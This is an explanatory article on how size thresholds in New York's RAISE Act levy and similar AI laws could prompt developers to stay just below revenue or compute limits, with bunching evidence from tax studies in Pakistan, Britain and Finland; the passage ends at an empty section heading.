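# How AI developers could avoid levies with size thresholds, and how to design against it

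## Size thresholds and the charges that AI developers face

A levy is a payment that a government requires from a defined group, often to cover the cost of regulating that group. Banks and insurers in New York pay one to the state department that supervises them. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers of AI models will pay one too, under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

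Levies of this kind usually spare small firms. A $2 million charge takes 20% of the revenue of a firm with $10 million in sales, but only 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. The state also has to pay to register and bill each firm, and small firms bring in little. Another argument for sparing small AI developers is that their systems pose less danger. New York's legislators wrote in their bill's findings, published by the New York State Senate, that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". On that view, a company with modest models and few customers needs less oversight.

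Legislators who want to exempt small firms need a size threshold, an amount of revenue, computing power or some other quantity above which a firm owes a charge or takes on a duty. Whether the threshold distorts what firms do depends a great deal on how the charge begins. A flat charge, which is the same fixed sum for every firm above the threshold, causes the trouble.

### Notches, kinks and bunching

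Suppose a government wants to charge firms with revenue above $500 million. It could charge each firm a flat $10 million or 2% of its revenue above $500 million. The table applies both charges to five invented firms (all figures in millions of dollars).

| Firm | Revenue with no charge in force | Flat charge owed | 2% charge owed | Revenue after firms respond to the flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
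| Alder | 480 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Birch | 499 | 0 | 0 | 499 |
| Cedar | 504 | 10 | 0.08 | 500 |
| Dogwood | 508 | 10 | 0.16 | 500 |
| Elm | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Cedar's last $4 million of revenue triggers a $10 million charge, so it would be better off without those sales even if they cost it nothing to make. Economists call a point where the total owed jumps a notch. Under the 2% charge, Cedar owes $80,000 on the same $4 million and has little reason to turn the customers away. The rate on each further dollar still rises from zero to 2% at $500 million, but the total owed does not jump. Economists call this a kink. Elm pays $10 million under either charge.

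If Cedar and Dogwood both come down to $500 million, three firms have revenues between $499 million and $500 million instead of only Birch, and none is just above the threshold. Bunching is the excess of firms just below a threshold, compared with the number expected there without the threshold. This comparison is hard in practice because an investigator sees only the revenues that firms report once the charge exists, and has to estimate what they would have been otherwise.

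Cedar could lower its reported revenue in two ways. It could turn away $4 million of business, which is a real response because the firm sells less. Or it could keep every customer and book $4 million of the sales through another company or in another year, which is a reporting response. In both cases, the reported revenue is the same and the state loses its $10 million.

### Whom the RAISE Act covers

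Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) put the threshold for "large developers" at $100 million of spending on compute, but the final text uses revenue instead. A developer near the compute threshold could have stayed under it by training less or more cheaply. To stay under the revenue threshold, it would have to sell less or make its revenue appear lower.

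Three definitions in the enacted text determine who pays. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. A large frontier developer is a frontier model developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

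"Person" here includes companies, so a developer's affiliates are its parent, its subsidiaries and its sister companies. If a laboratory earns $200 million and its parent earns $400 million from something unrelated to AI, the group earns $600 million and the laboratory is a large frontier developer. A rule that adds related entities together before applying a threshold is called an aggregation rule. Without one, developers could very easily escape a flat charge.

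The 10^26 figure is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that have fractional parts, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. For example, 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 in about 29 days. New York's total also includes compute from the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run, and from other material modifications that the developer makes to an existing model.

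A developer owes the charge only if it meets both tests. Meeting the compute test is close to irreversible, because a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The revenue test resets every January. Liability in 2027 will depend on revenue in 2026, so a developer that began thinking about the levy when registration opened in November had about seven weeks to affect its first-year liability.

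Other obligations begin at $500 million along with the charge. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Above $500 million, a developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and renew a disclosure statement at least every two years. Civil penalties also start at that threshold. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. An estimate of a firm's incentive to stay at $499 million therefore has to include these duties and penalties as well as the levy.

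### What New York will charge

The Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs". No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and is "paying the required share".

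"Pro rata" means in proportion, and the legislature did not specify in proportion to what. The department could divide the bill by revenue, training compute or number of frontier models, or it could count each developer as one unit and charge them all the same. The choice greatly affects how much the smallest developer owes. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, put the state budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. Suppose the department recovers that sum in a year from five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion (the number of developers and their revenue are invented). Each would owe $2.08 million if the shares were equal, but a developer with revenue just over $500 million would owe about $52,000 if the shares were proportional to revenue.

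Both versions create a notch. Even the proportional share applies to a developer's whole revenue once the developer crosses the threshold, so the total owed jumps from nothing to $52,000. But this is one-fortieth of the jump under equal shares, and a company would hardly reorganise to avoid it.

The $10.4 million is a weak guide to the eventual bill. It comes from one press report, part of it pays for systems that the state will build once, and the report gives no indication of how much the department means to recover from developers. The office that runs the scheme, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), also has other work. At a budget hearing in February, Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, described it as a central body for digital safety and the governance of technology generally (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on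 FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so somebody will have to decide how much of DIGIT's rent and management to include in that cost.

Public accounts of the law from autumn 2026 do not give the formula for the assessments. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* listed an obligation to "pay assessments" without further detail. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from after 17 November, advised developers that assessment payments "require attention" but gave no amount, formula or date. This coverage includes no proposed assessment rule or list of payers, though that does not show that none exists. Anyone who has to budget for the charge should check the department's website and the State Register, where New York's agencies give notice of proposed rules.

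DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Its portal opened on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register.

The department's past practice gives some hint about the formula. Since April 2023 it has billed the virtual-currency companies it licenses for the cost of supervising them. CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation* describes four quarterly estimates followed by a final bill that corrects them, based partly on custody (the assets a company holds for customers) and transactions. When the department first proposed the scheme, Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported that bills would scale with company size. A reasonable guess is that AI developers' shares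 would scale with size too, but the crypto rule does not bind the department here, and AI companies have no obvious equivalent of custody to measure.

Developers that ignore the levy face separate penalties. Failing to file a disclosure statement, or to correct a false one, costs $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 over a full year. DIGIT may also collect "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean either the unpaid bill itself or a second sum on top of it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work against companies that fail to register.

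### Thresholds in other laws, and who is near them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds as New York. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test for these duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's provider takes on extra obligations unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

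| Law | Training compute | Revenue with affiliates, preceding year | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework, register, summarise internal risks each quarter, pay a share of oversight costs |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework |
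| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's, with independent safety audits added. An audit requirement is not a levy, but the cost of an audit need not grow with the size of the firm, so a size threshold for audits can create a notch in much the same way. The Illinois size test may differ from those in other states' laws, so a developer should check the text of the Act itself.

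The best-known developers have revenue too far above the $500 million threshold to get under it by trimming sales. Infobae and The Paypers both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, and each has revenue well above the threshold. Alphabet and Meta, which develop models inside much larger businesses, each take in more than $100 billion a year, at least two hundred times the threshold.

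Two kinds of company can still choose whether to stay below a threshold. The first is an independent developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations but is still building up its sales, so whether it owes anything depends on its revenue. The second is a large, profitable company whose biggest model so far falls a little short of 10^26. It passed the revenue threshold long ago, so the size of its next training run will decide whether it owes anything.

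Press figures are not precise enough to identify developers of the first sort. Reports about AI companies often quote an annualised run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, whereas New York counts a group's actual revenue over a calendar year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be well above its revenue for the year. If a developer's sales double steadily over the year and end it at a run rate of $690 million, it has taken in only about $498 million, which is still below the threshold. A company growing that fast is also near the threshold only briefly. It might take in $300 million one year and $600 million the next, and so cross the threshold without ever reporting an annual total close to it.

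DIGIT's list won't include these companies, since a developer with revenue below $500 million has no disclosure statement to file. The one public sign of them is in the transparency reports that any frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new model in New York. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so a report without these summaries would suggest that the developer considers itself below the revenue threshold.

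### Three routes under a threshold

New York has not yet sent out its first bills, and no developer is known to have avoided an AI levy by any of the routes below. These routes follow from how legislators have drawn the thresholds.

The first is entity splitting, in which a developer divides one business among several legal entities so that each falls below the revenue threshold. New York's affiliate rule blocks the simple version, and whether other versions work depends on the meaning of "control".

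A developer could also split the training across several runs or several companies so that no single count of operations exceeds 10^26.

A developer could also keep a model just below the compute threshold, or delay the work or sales that would take it over, until crossing the threshold costs less or the rules change.

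## Calculating what a developer gains by staying below the threshold

With each of these routes, the developer loses sales, pays lawyers to rearrange its companies, or ends up with a weaker model. A developer that cares only about money will take a route if it saves more than it costs, so the designer of a levy can work out beforehand which developers have a reason to try.

### The dominated range

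Take a developer whose revenue R would come out a little above the threshold T. If it does nothing, it pays the flat charge F and keeps the profit on its sales above the threshold. Call the profit on each further dollar of revenue m, so that those sales earn it m × (R − T). If it shrinks to T instead, it gives up that profit and owes nothing. Shrinking pays whenever

m × (R − T) < F, which is the same as R − T < F/m.

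The revenues that satisfy this condition are called the dominated range. A firm in this range is just above a notch and would earn more by shrinking to the threshold. The range is F/m wide.

Suppose the threshold is $500 million, as in New York, and assume a charge of $2 million and a profit of 50 cents on each further dollar of revenue. The dominated range is then $2 million / 0.5 = $4 million wide, or 0.8% of the threshold. A developer heading for $501 million would save $2 million by shrinking and lose $500,000 of profit, for a net gain of $1.5 million. At $503 million the gain falls to $500,000, and at $504 million it is zero. No developer can gain more than the $2 million charge.

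The width of the range depends heavily on m, the profit per dollar on the sales the developer would drop. A sensible firm drops its least profitable contracts first, so using the average margin from its accounts will tend to give too narrow a range. If those contracts earn only 10 cents on the dollar, the range is $20 million wide. Turning away customers who would have renewed narrows the range, because the developer also loses later years' profit. Corporate income tax makes no difference as long as the developer can deduct the levy, since the tax then reduces the levy and the lost profit in the same proportion.

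The width of the range, F/m, does not depend on the threshold T. A $2 million charge produces a $4 million range whether the threshold is $100 million or $100 billion.

The calculation so far covers a real response, in which the developer gives up the sales. For a reporting response, the cost of moving a dollar of revenue elsewhere on paper replaces m, and that cost can be tiny. Suppose a developer could book sales through another company for 2 cents per dollar, after paying $1 million to set up the arrangement. The remaining $1 million of savings would cover moving $50 million of sales, so a developer with revenue of almost $550 million would gain from doing so. Avoidance on paper can therefore be profitable for firms far outside the $4 million range, unless the law counts the moved sales anyway.

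### Adding the duties that begin at the same threshold

A developer that crosses $500 million takes on duties as well as the levy. If the duties cost it D a year, the range becomes (F + D)/m. Assuming D is $10 million, the range is $12 million / 0.5 = $24 million, or 4.8% of the threshold. The levy accounts for only $4 million of that.

D covers only the duties that start at the threshold. It includes the cost of writing a safety framework, following it and reviewing it every year, but not the cost of incident reports, which smaller frontier developers must also submit. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a privately held developer above the threshold must also list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or did in the preceding five years. Some investors might pay a fair amount to avoid being listed.

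A developer that stays below New York's $500 million threshold also stays below California's. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Complying with both laws costs less than complying with each separately, since one safety framework could serve for much of both, but a developer can be penalized under both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts California's penalties at up to $1 million per violation.

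Is $10 million a year realistic? The published estimates are rough, and they mostly come out well below it.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the European rules for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. It allowed about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million per model was 0.07% of the estimated investment in the model. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and so had a reason to produce a low estimate, but it assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, which both raise the figure. Its estimate for a model with a hundredth of the compute was still €0.8 million, so the cost behaves much like a flat charge.

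Critics of regulation have not produced much larger estimates. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, even the highest figure comes to about $843,000. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and that version of the bill included third-party audits, which the final Act does not require.

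Cost estimates varied more widely for a federal proposal to require quarterly reports from frontier developers. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that the Commerce Department's estimate came to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. Industry groups said this was far too low. One executive, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company rather than a frontier AI developer, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

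On this evidence, $10 million is too high for paperwork and testing alone. With D at $1.5 million, the dominated range is $7 million wide. But the estimates leave out the cost of following a framework after it is written. A developer whose own framework requires it to hold back a model for a month could lose more in sales than it spends on compliance staff in a year. For other developers, D could be close to zero. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer that would have written one anyway doesn't save that cost by staying below the threshold.

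*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes two incentives under the EU's AI Act: high compliance costs push firms to escape as many requirements as they can, while heavy fines push them to stay within the letter of the law. It calls the result "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. A developer that turns away customers to finish the year with $499 million in revenue complies with the letter of New York's law. Because the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, heavier penalties make staying below the threshold more attractive.

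### Sharing a fixed budget equally

F has been a fixed number so far, but if New York recovers a fixed budget in equal shares, F depends on how many developers pay. The table assumes a budget of $10 million, a profit of 50 cents on each further dollar, and no other duties.

| Developers paying | Share of each | Width of the dominated range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 7 | $1.43 million | $2.9 million |
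| 6 | $1.67 million | $3.3 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $3.33 million | $6.7 million |

Each developer that drops below the threshold raises the levy for those that remain, which gives them more reason to shrink too. Suppose that three of the eight developers are heading for revenues of $502 million, $502.8 million and $503.2 million. At first, only the $502 million developer gains by shrinking. When it drops out, each remaining developer's share rises to $1.43 million, and the developer at $502.8 million is better off shrinking too. The share then rises to $1.67 million, which is enough to make shrinking worthwhile for the third. The five that remain pay $2 million each.

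This chain needs several developers just above the threshold, and with so few payers there may be none. If the other seven are all billion-dollar companies, one exit raises each company's levy by about $180,000, and they stay above the threshold. They have a reason to complain, because they make up the lost payment while the state still collects its $10 million.

Charging each developer in proportion to its revenue would remove most of the effect, because a developer with revenue just above $500 million would owe too little for its exit to raise the other developers' bills much.

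### A threshold on training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists resistance to avoidance as one merit of a compute threshold. A developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, which is generally less dangerous. On this argument, a developer that uses less compute to escape the rules also reduces the risk the rules were meant to address.

The argument works for large cuts, but a developer near the threshold needs only a small one. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls in a regular way as training compute rises. A simple version of this relationship, called a scaling law, makes loss proportional to C^(−a), where C is training compute and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, an illustrative value (the true one depends on the model and the data), cutting compute by 10% multiplies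 the loss by 0.9^(−0.05), or about 1.005, which is a rise of roughly 0.5%. Halving compute would raise the loss by about 3.5%, and a tenfold cut would raise it by about 12%.

The developer also saves money on the smaller run. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024 prices. A company that already has more than $500 million in revenue might plan a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The part above the threshold costs $7 million and lowers the model's loss by about 0.5%. With no threshold, the company would go ahead if it valued that improvement at more than $7 million. With a $2 million levy and $10 million of duties starting at 10^26, it would have to value the improvement at more than $19 million. A company that values it at anything between $7 million and $19 million would trim the run to below the threshold.

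By contrast, a developer heading for $550 million in revenue would have to give up $50 million of sales to get down to $500 million. At 50 cents of profit per dollar of sales, that would lose it $25 million of profit, so it would not do this to save $12 million.

The problem in the compute example grows as computing power gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the $7 million would now be closer to $3.5 million, while the levy and duties would be unchanged.

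The value of the 0.5% is uncertain. Capabilities don't always follow loss smoothly, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, and a developer could lose a lot of business if its model falls just short of a valuable skill. Still, a developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts and plan to stop at 0.99 × 10^26. It has much less control over annual revenue, which depends on what its customers buy.

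### A threshold on research spending

New York's abandoned $100 million threshold for compute spending was of this general type. The bill containing it also covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, offers a broader version. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

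The same formula applies, with m replaced by what the last dollars of research earn beyond their own cost. If that is 20 cents per dollar, a $2 million levy creates a range of $10 million above the $1 billion threshold, and adding $10 million of duties widens the range to $60 million. The figure could easily be lower than 20 cents, because companies tend to keep adding projects until the next one barely pays for itself. Dropping the weakest projects would then cost a company very little. It would also leave the public with less research, possibly including safety research if that counts towards the total.

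| Threshold based on | What a developer gives up to get below it | How well it can aim | What it can try on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Profit on the lost sales, and any renewals | Poorly until late in the year | Book sales through another company or in another year |
| Training compute | A little capability, less the saving on compute | Very well, before training starts | Divide the run, or dispute which operations count |
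| Research spending | Its least valuable projects | Well, since it sets the budget | Reclassify research as product work, or divide it among companies |

### The case for revenue and the case for spending

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that revenue is the best way to tell small developers from large ones. It says that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, while a startup may have to spend heavily on training before it sells anything.

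They also argue that nobody can reliably say what a model cost. If one developer spends $10 million on fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million to train, it is unclear which figure a regulator should use. The final training run may also be a small part of the total, since they estimate, without giving data, that up to 90% of the cost of development comes before it.

They wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, including the sort that a revenue threshold would exempt. They concede that a low revenue threshold, such as the $5 million proposed in Colorado, would catch startups too. They write more favourably about much higher thresholds, such as the $100 billion proposed in Texas.

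They barely discuss avoidance, but the arithmetic mostly supports them. A developer with a healthy profit margin loses a lot of money by giving up revenue, and revenue is hard to steer to an exact figure. The weakness of a revenue threshold is that a laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train frontier models, sell almost nothing and owe no levy, without doing anything to avoid it. If legislators exempt small developers because they pose less danger, exempting such a laboratory is a mistake.

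Their point about allocating costs is a good objection to a threshold based on the cost of a single model. It is a weaker objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, which counts everything a company spends on AI research, including the work before the final training run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the compute threshold. They point out that people can count training compute in several defensible ways, which gives companies an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold and regulators a reason to audit them. They also expect that a spending threshold would need updating less often than a compute threshold.

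That last claim is only partly convincing. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Allowing for cheaper computing, spending on those runs would have grown nearly threefold a year, so a threshold fixed at $1 billion would also soon be out of date for the largest developers. The claim is more convincing for smaller companies, because as computing gets cheaper they can cross a fixed compute threshold without spending any more, while staying below a spending threshold.

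Ball and Ramakrishnan consider one form of avoidance, in which a developer splits its research budget among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is a reasonable answer to entity splitting, but it doesn't help with a company that really does spend only $990 million. That company would not be covered even if everyone could see what it was doing.

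For a levy, revenue looks like the better main test, with spending as a second test for well-funded laboratories that sell little. How a law combines two tests matters as much as which tests it uses. New York requires a developer to meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so a developer can escape by staying below whichever threshold costs less to avoid. If meeting either test were enough, it would have to stay below both thresholds.

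### What growth does to the calculation

Whether a developer owes New York's levy depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $503 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028. If it reduces its 2027 revenue to $500 million, it only delays the levy by a year, from 2028 to 2029, because its 2028 revenue will still be above the threshold.

Staying below the threshold for that year may cost the developer more than it seems. If the customers it turns away would have stayed for three years at the same profit, each dollar of lost revenue costs $1.50 rather than 50 cents (ignoring interest), and the dominated range for the levy alone shrinks from $4 million to $1.3 million. The developer also saves less on duties than it seems, because a year's delay only postpones the work of setting up its compliance system.

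Moving sales into the next year is much cheaper. The same developer could start $3 million of contracts in January instead of December. At 10% interest, a month's delay in payment costs it about $25,000, and the extra revenue in 2028 does no harm because the developer will be far over the threshold that year anyway. A developer whose revenue is steady at $503 million can't keep this up so easily, because it has to push $3 million into the second year, $6 million into the third and $9 million into the fourth.

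Growth also makes a developer less likely to land in the dominated range at all. The table gives the chance that one of a growing developer's annual totals falls in that range, if the year-end is equally likely to come at any point in its growth.

| Annual growth in revenue | Range of $4 million (levy only) | Range of $24 million (levy and duties) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 8% | 49% |

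If a developer's revenue doubles every year, it will probably go from below the range to above it in a single year. A developer whose revenue has levelled off near $500 million could stay within the range for years and avoid the levy each year.

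## Predicting the response from taxes, labour law and financial regulation

Developers in the dominated range would gain by shrinking to the threshold, but some would miss the opportunity and others would find it too much trouble. Until New York sends out its first bills, nobody can measure how many would shrink. But *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes notches in a wide range of taxes, and economists have measured how people and firms responded to several of them.

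### How bunching estimation works

An investigator first sorts firms into narrow size bands, called bins, and counts the firms in each. Without a threshold, the count usually changes smoothly from one bin to the next. The investigator therefore leaves out the bins around the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and uses it to estimate how many firms the omitted bins would have held without the threshold. The table gives an invented result for a flat charge that begins at $500 million. To keep the sums easy, the expected count is 20 in every bin, but in practice it would vary from bin to bin.

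| Revenue ($ millions) | Firms counted | Firms expected without the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 497–498 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 498–499 | 26 | 20 | +6 |
| 499–500 | 44 | 20 | +24 |
| 500–501 | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| 501–502 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 502–503 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 503–504 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 504–505 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

There are 30 more firms than expected just below $500 million and 30 fewer just above it. If all the extra firms moved down from above the threshold, the excess must equal the shortfall. Researchers use this to decide how many bins to leave out, extending the omitted region upwards until the two match.

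The usual measure of bunching, the excess mass, is the number of extra firms divided by the number expected in an average bin:

b = Σ(c − ĉ) / (average ĉ)

Here c is the number of firms counted in a bin, ĉ is the number expected, and the sum runs over the omitted bins below the threshold. In the example, b is 30/20 = 1.5. Since the bins are $1 million wide, the number of firms that moved equals the number the curve predicts in the first $1.5 million above the threshold. An excess mass means little without the bin width, because the same 1.5 would represent a response a tenth as large if the bins were $100,000 wide.

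The gap also shows how much revenue firms would give up to stay below the threshold. It closes at $504 million, so the most determined firm gave up almost $4 million. If that revenue would have earned 50 cents of profit per dollar, staying below the threshold was worth almost $2 million to the firm. An investigator can use the dominated-range formula in reverse like this to estimate the cost of a duty that firms aren't billed for.

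These estimates depend on the fitted curve. Firms sometimes gather at round numbers for reasons unrelated to any rule, which could distort estimates at New York's $500 million threshold. The counts also can't distinguish firms that changed their actual size from firms that changed only the size they reported.

### Why many taxpayers stay in the dominated range

In the example, the curve predicts 80 firms between $500 million and $504 million. With a $2 million charge and a profit of 50 cents on the dollar, all of them would gain by shrinking, but 50 remain in that range.

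Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found the same thing on a large scale in Pakistan, using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return between 2006 and 2008. Each tax bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so every bracket began with a notch. Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 5% above 100,000 rupees (these figures are invented). Someone who earns 100,000 rupees keeps 98,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 95,950. Anyone earning between 100,000 and about 103,000 rupees could take home more by working less.

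Kleven and Waseem found clear bunching below the notches and gaps above them, but about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in the dominated ranges stayed there. They calculated that, without whatever was holding people back, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. To get these figures, they divided the observed bunching by the share of people who responded. In the invented example, 30 of the 80 firms responded, so the same calculation gives 30 ÷ (30/80) = 80. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, presents this combination of the excess and the gap as a general method.

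One obstacle was that employees can't easily arrange to earn slightly less, whereas self-employed people can turn down a job or leave it off their tax return. Another was inattention. People who had more experience of filing returns or seemed more sophisticated as taxpayers were less likely to end up in a dominated range. Those who had made the mistake before were more likely to make it again.

In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule with kinks instead of notches. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks.

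### British companies at the VAT threshold

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales. A registered business charges it to customers, reclaims the VAT on its own purchases, and sends the difference to the government. A British business must register once its annual turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. The threshold creates a notch, because a business that has to register owes VAT on all its sales from then on, not just those above the threshold.

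*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) linked VAT records to corporation tax records for 968,353 companies, giving about 3.5 million annual turnover figures. The curve was fitted to turnover in £1,000 bins, leaving out the range from £14,000 below the threshold to £24,000 above it. The excess mass was 1.36, with a standard error of 0.20, so the number of companies that had moved below the threshold was roughly the number the curve predicts in the first £1,360 above it.

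The gap above the threshold was shallow partly because 43% of the companies below it had registered voluntarily. A company that buys a lot of supplies can gain by registering, since it can then reclaim the VAT on them. If its customers are registered businesses, they can reclaim the VAT it charges, so they don't mind paying it.

Liu and colleagues used these differences to check whether the tax caused the bunching. Among companies that seemed unlikely to register voluntarily, the excess mass was about 0.5 in the industries that sold least to the public and about 1.4 in those that sold most. It was also larger in more competitive industries, where companies have trouble raising prices to cover the tax. Among companies that seemed likely to register anyway, the excess mass stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 however much they sold to the public.

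The figure of 1.36 is probably too low, because the tax records measure turnover slightly differently from the VAT rules, which blurs the peak at the threshold. The sample also leaves out companies that belonged to a VAT group (related companies that file a single VAT return), while the developers that New York's affiliate rule is aimed at may belong to large groups.

### Paperwork and tax in Finland

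The British figures don't distinguish the cost of the tax from the cost of the paperwork. This matters a great deal for New York, where a developer that crosses $500 million takes on both a levy and a set of duties. Finland changed the tax and the paperwork at different times, and *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2016) measures the bunching before and after each change.

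Until 2004, a Finnish firm with annual sales above €8,500 owed VAT on everything it sold. That year, the government introduced a relief that made the tax rise gradually from zero above the threshold. For a firm with sales of €10,000 and no purchases to deduct, the bill fell from €2,200 to €250. In 2010, small firms began to file VAT reports once a year instead of every month, and could claim the relief by ticking a box rather than filling in a separate form.

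| Period | VAT just above the threshold | Reporting | Excess mass (€100 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Jumps to the full amount | Monthly | 3.63 |
| 2004–2009 | Rises gradually, if the firm claims relief on a separate form | Monthly | 3.42 |
| 2010–2013 | Rises gradually, if the firm ticks a box | Yearly | 2.08 |

Cutting the tax made no statistically significant difference to the bunching. Harju and colleagues calculated that the excess mass would have fallen to about 0.9 if firms had been responding only to the tax. Simplifying the paperwork reduced the excess mass by more than a third. The published article, *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (2019), concludes that compliance costs, rather than the tax rate, caused the response.

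The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Only about 30% of the firms just above the threshold claimed the relief before 2010, compared with about 60% after. Firms that didn't claim it, perhaps because they didn't know about it or thought the form too much trouble, still faced the old notch. Part of the later fall in bunching could therefore be a delayed response to the tax cut.

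Harju and colleagues ran two more tests. From 2007 to 2011, Finland cut the VAT rate for hairdressers from 22% to 8% but left beauty salons at the full rate. Bunching fell by similar amounts in both trades, so the cut itself seems to have had no effect. But the standard error on the difference was 1.07, against an excess mass of about 7 for hairdressers before the cut, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. They also looked at firms that had registered voluntarily and were already doing the paperwork. These firms did not bunch, but firms that choose to register are unlikely to be the ones most anxious to avoid VAT.

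VATT's *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small* estimates the average compliance cost at about €1,600 per entrepreneur. The estimate is based on the value that firms gave up to stay below the threshold, and it assumes that the tax itself did not influence that decision. If it did, the true compliance cost is lower.

VATT also reported no evidence that firm splitting caused the bunching. Nearly 70% of the firms in the sample were sole proprietorships, and a Finnish entrepreneur cannot register more than one of those for tax purposes, so most owners had little chance to split their business. Among partnerships and corporations, Harju and colleagues found that owners just below the threshold had more firms each than owners just above it. This suggests that some owners who could split their business did so, but splitting can't explain the overall result, because sole proprietors bunched the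 most.

### Growth near the British threshold

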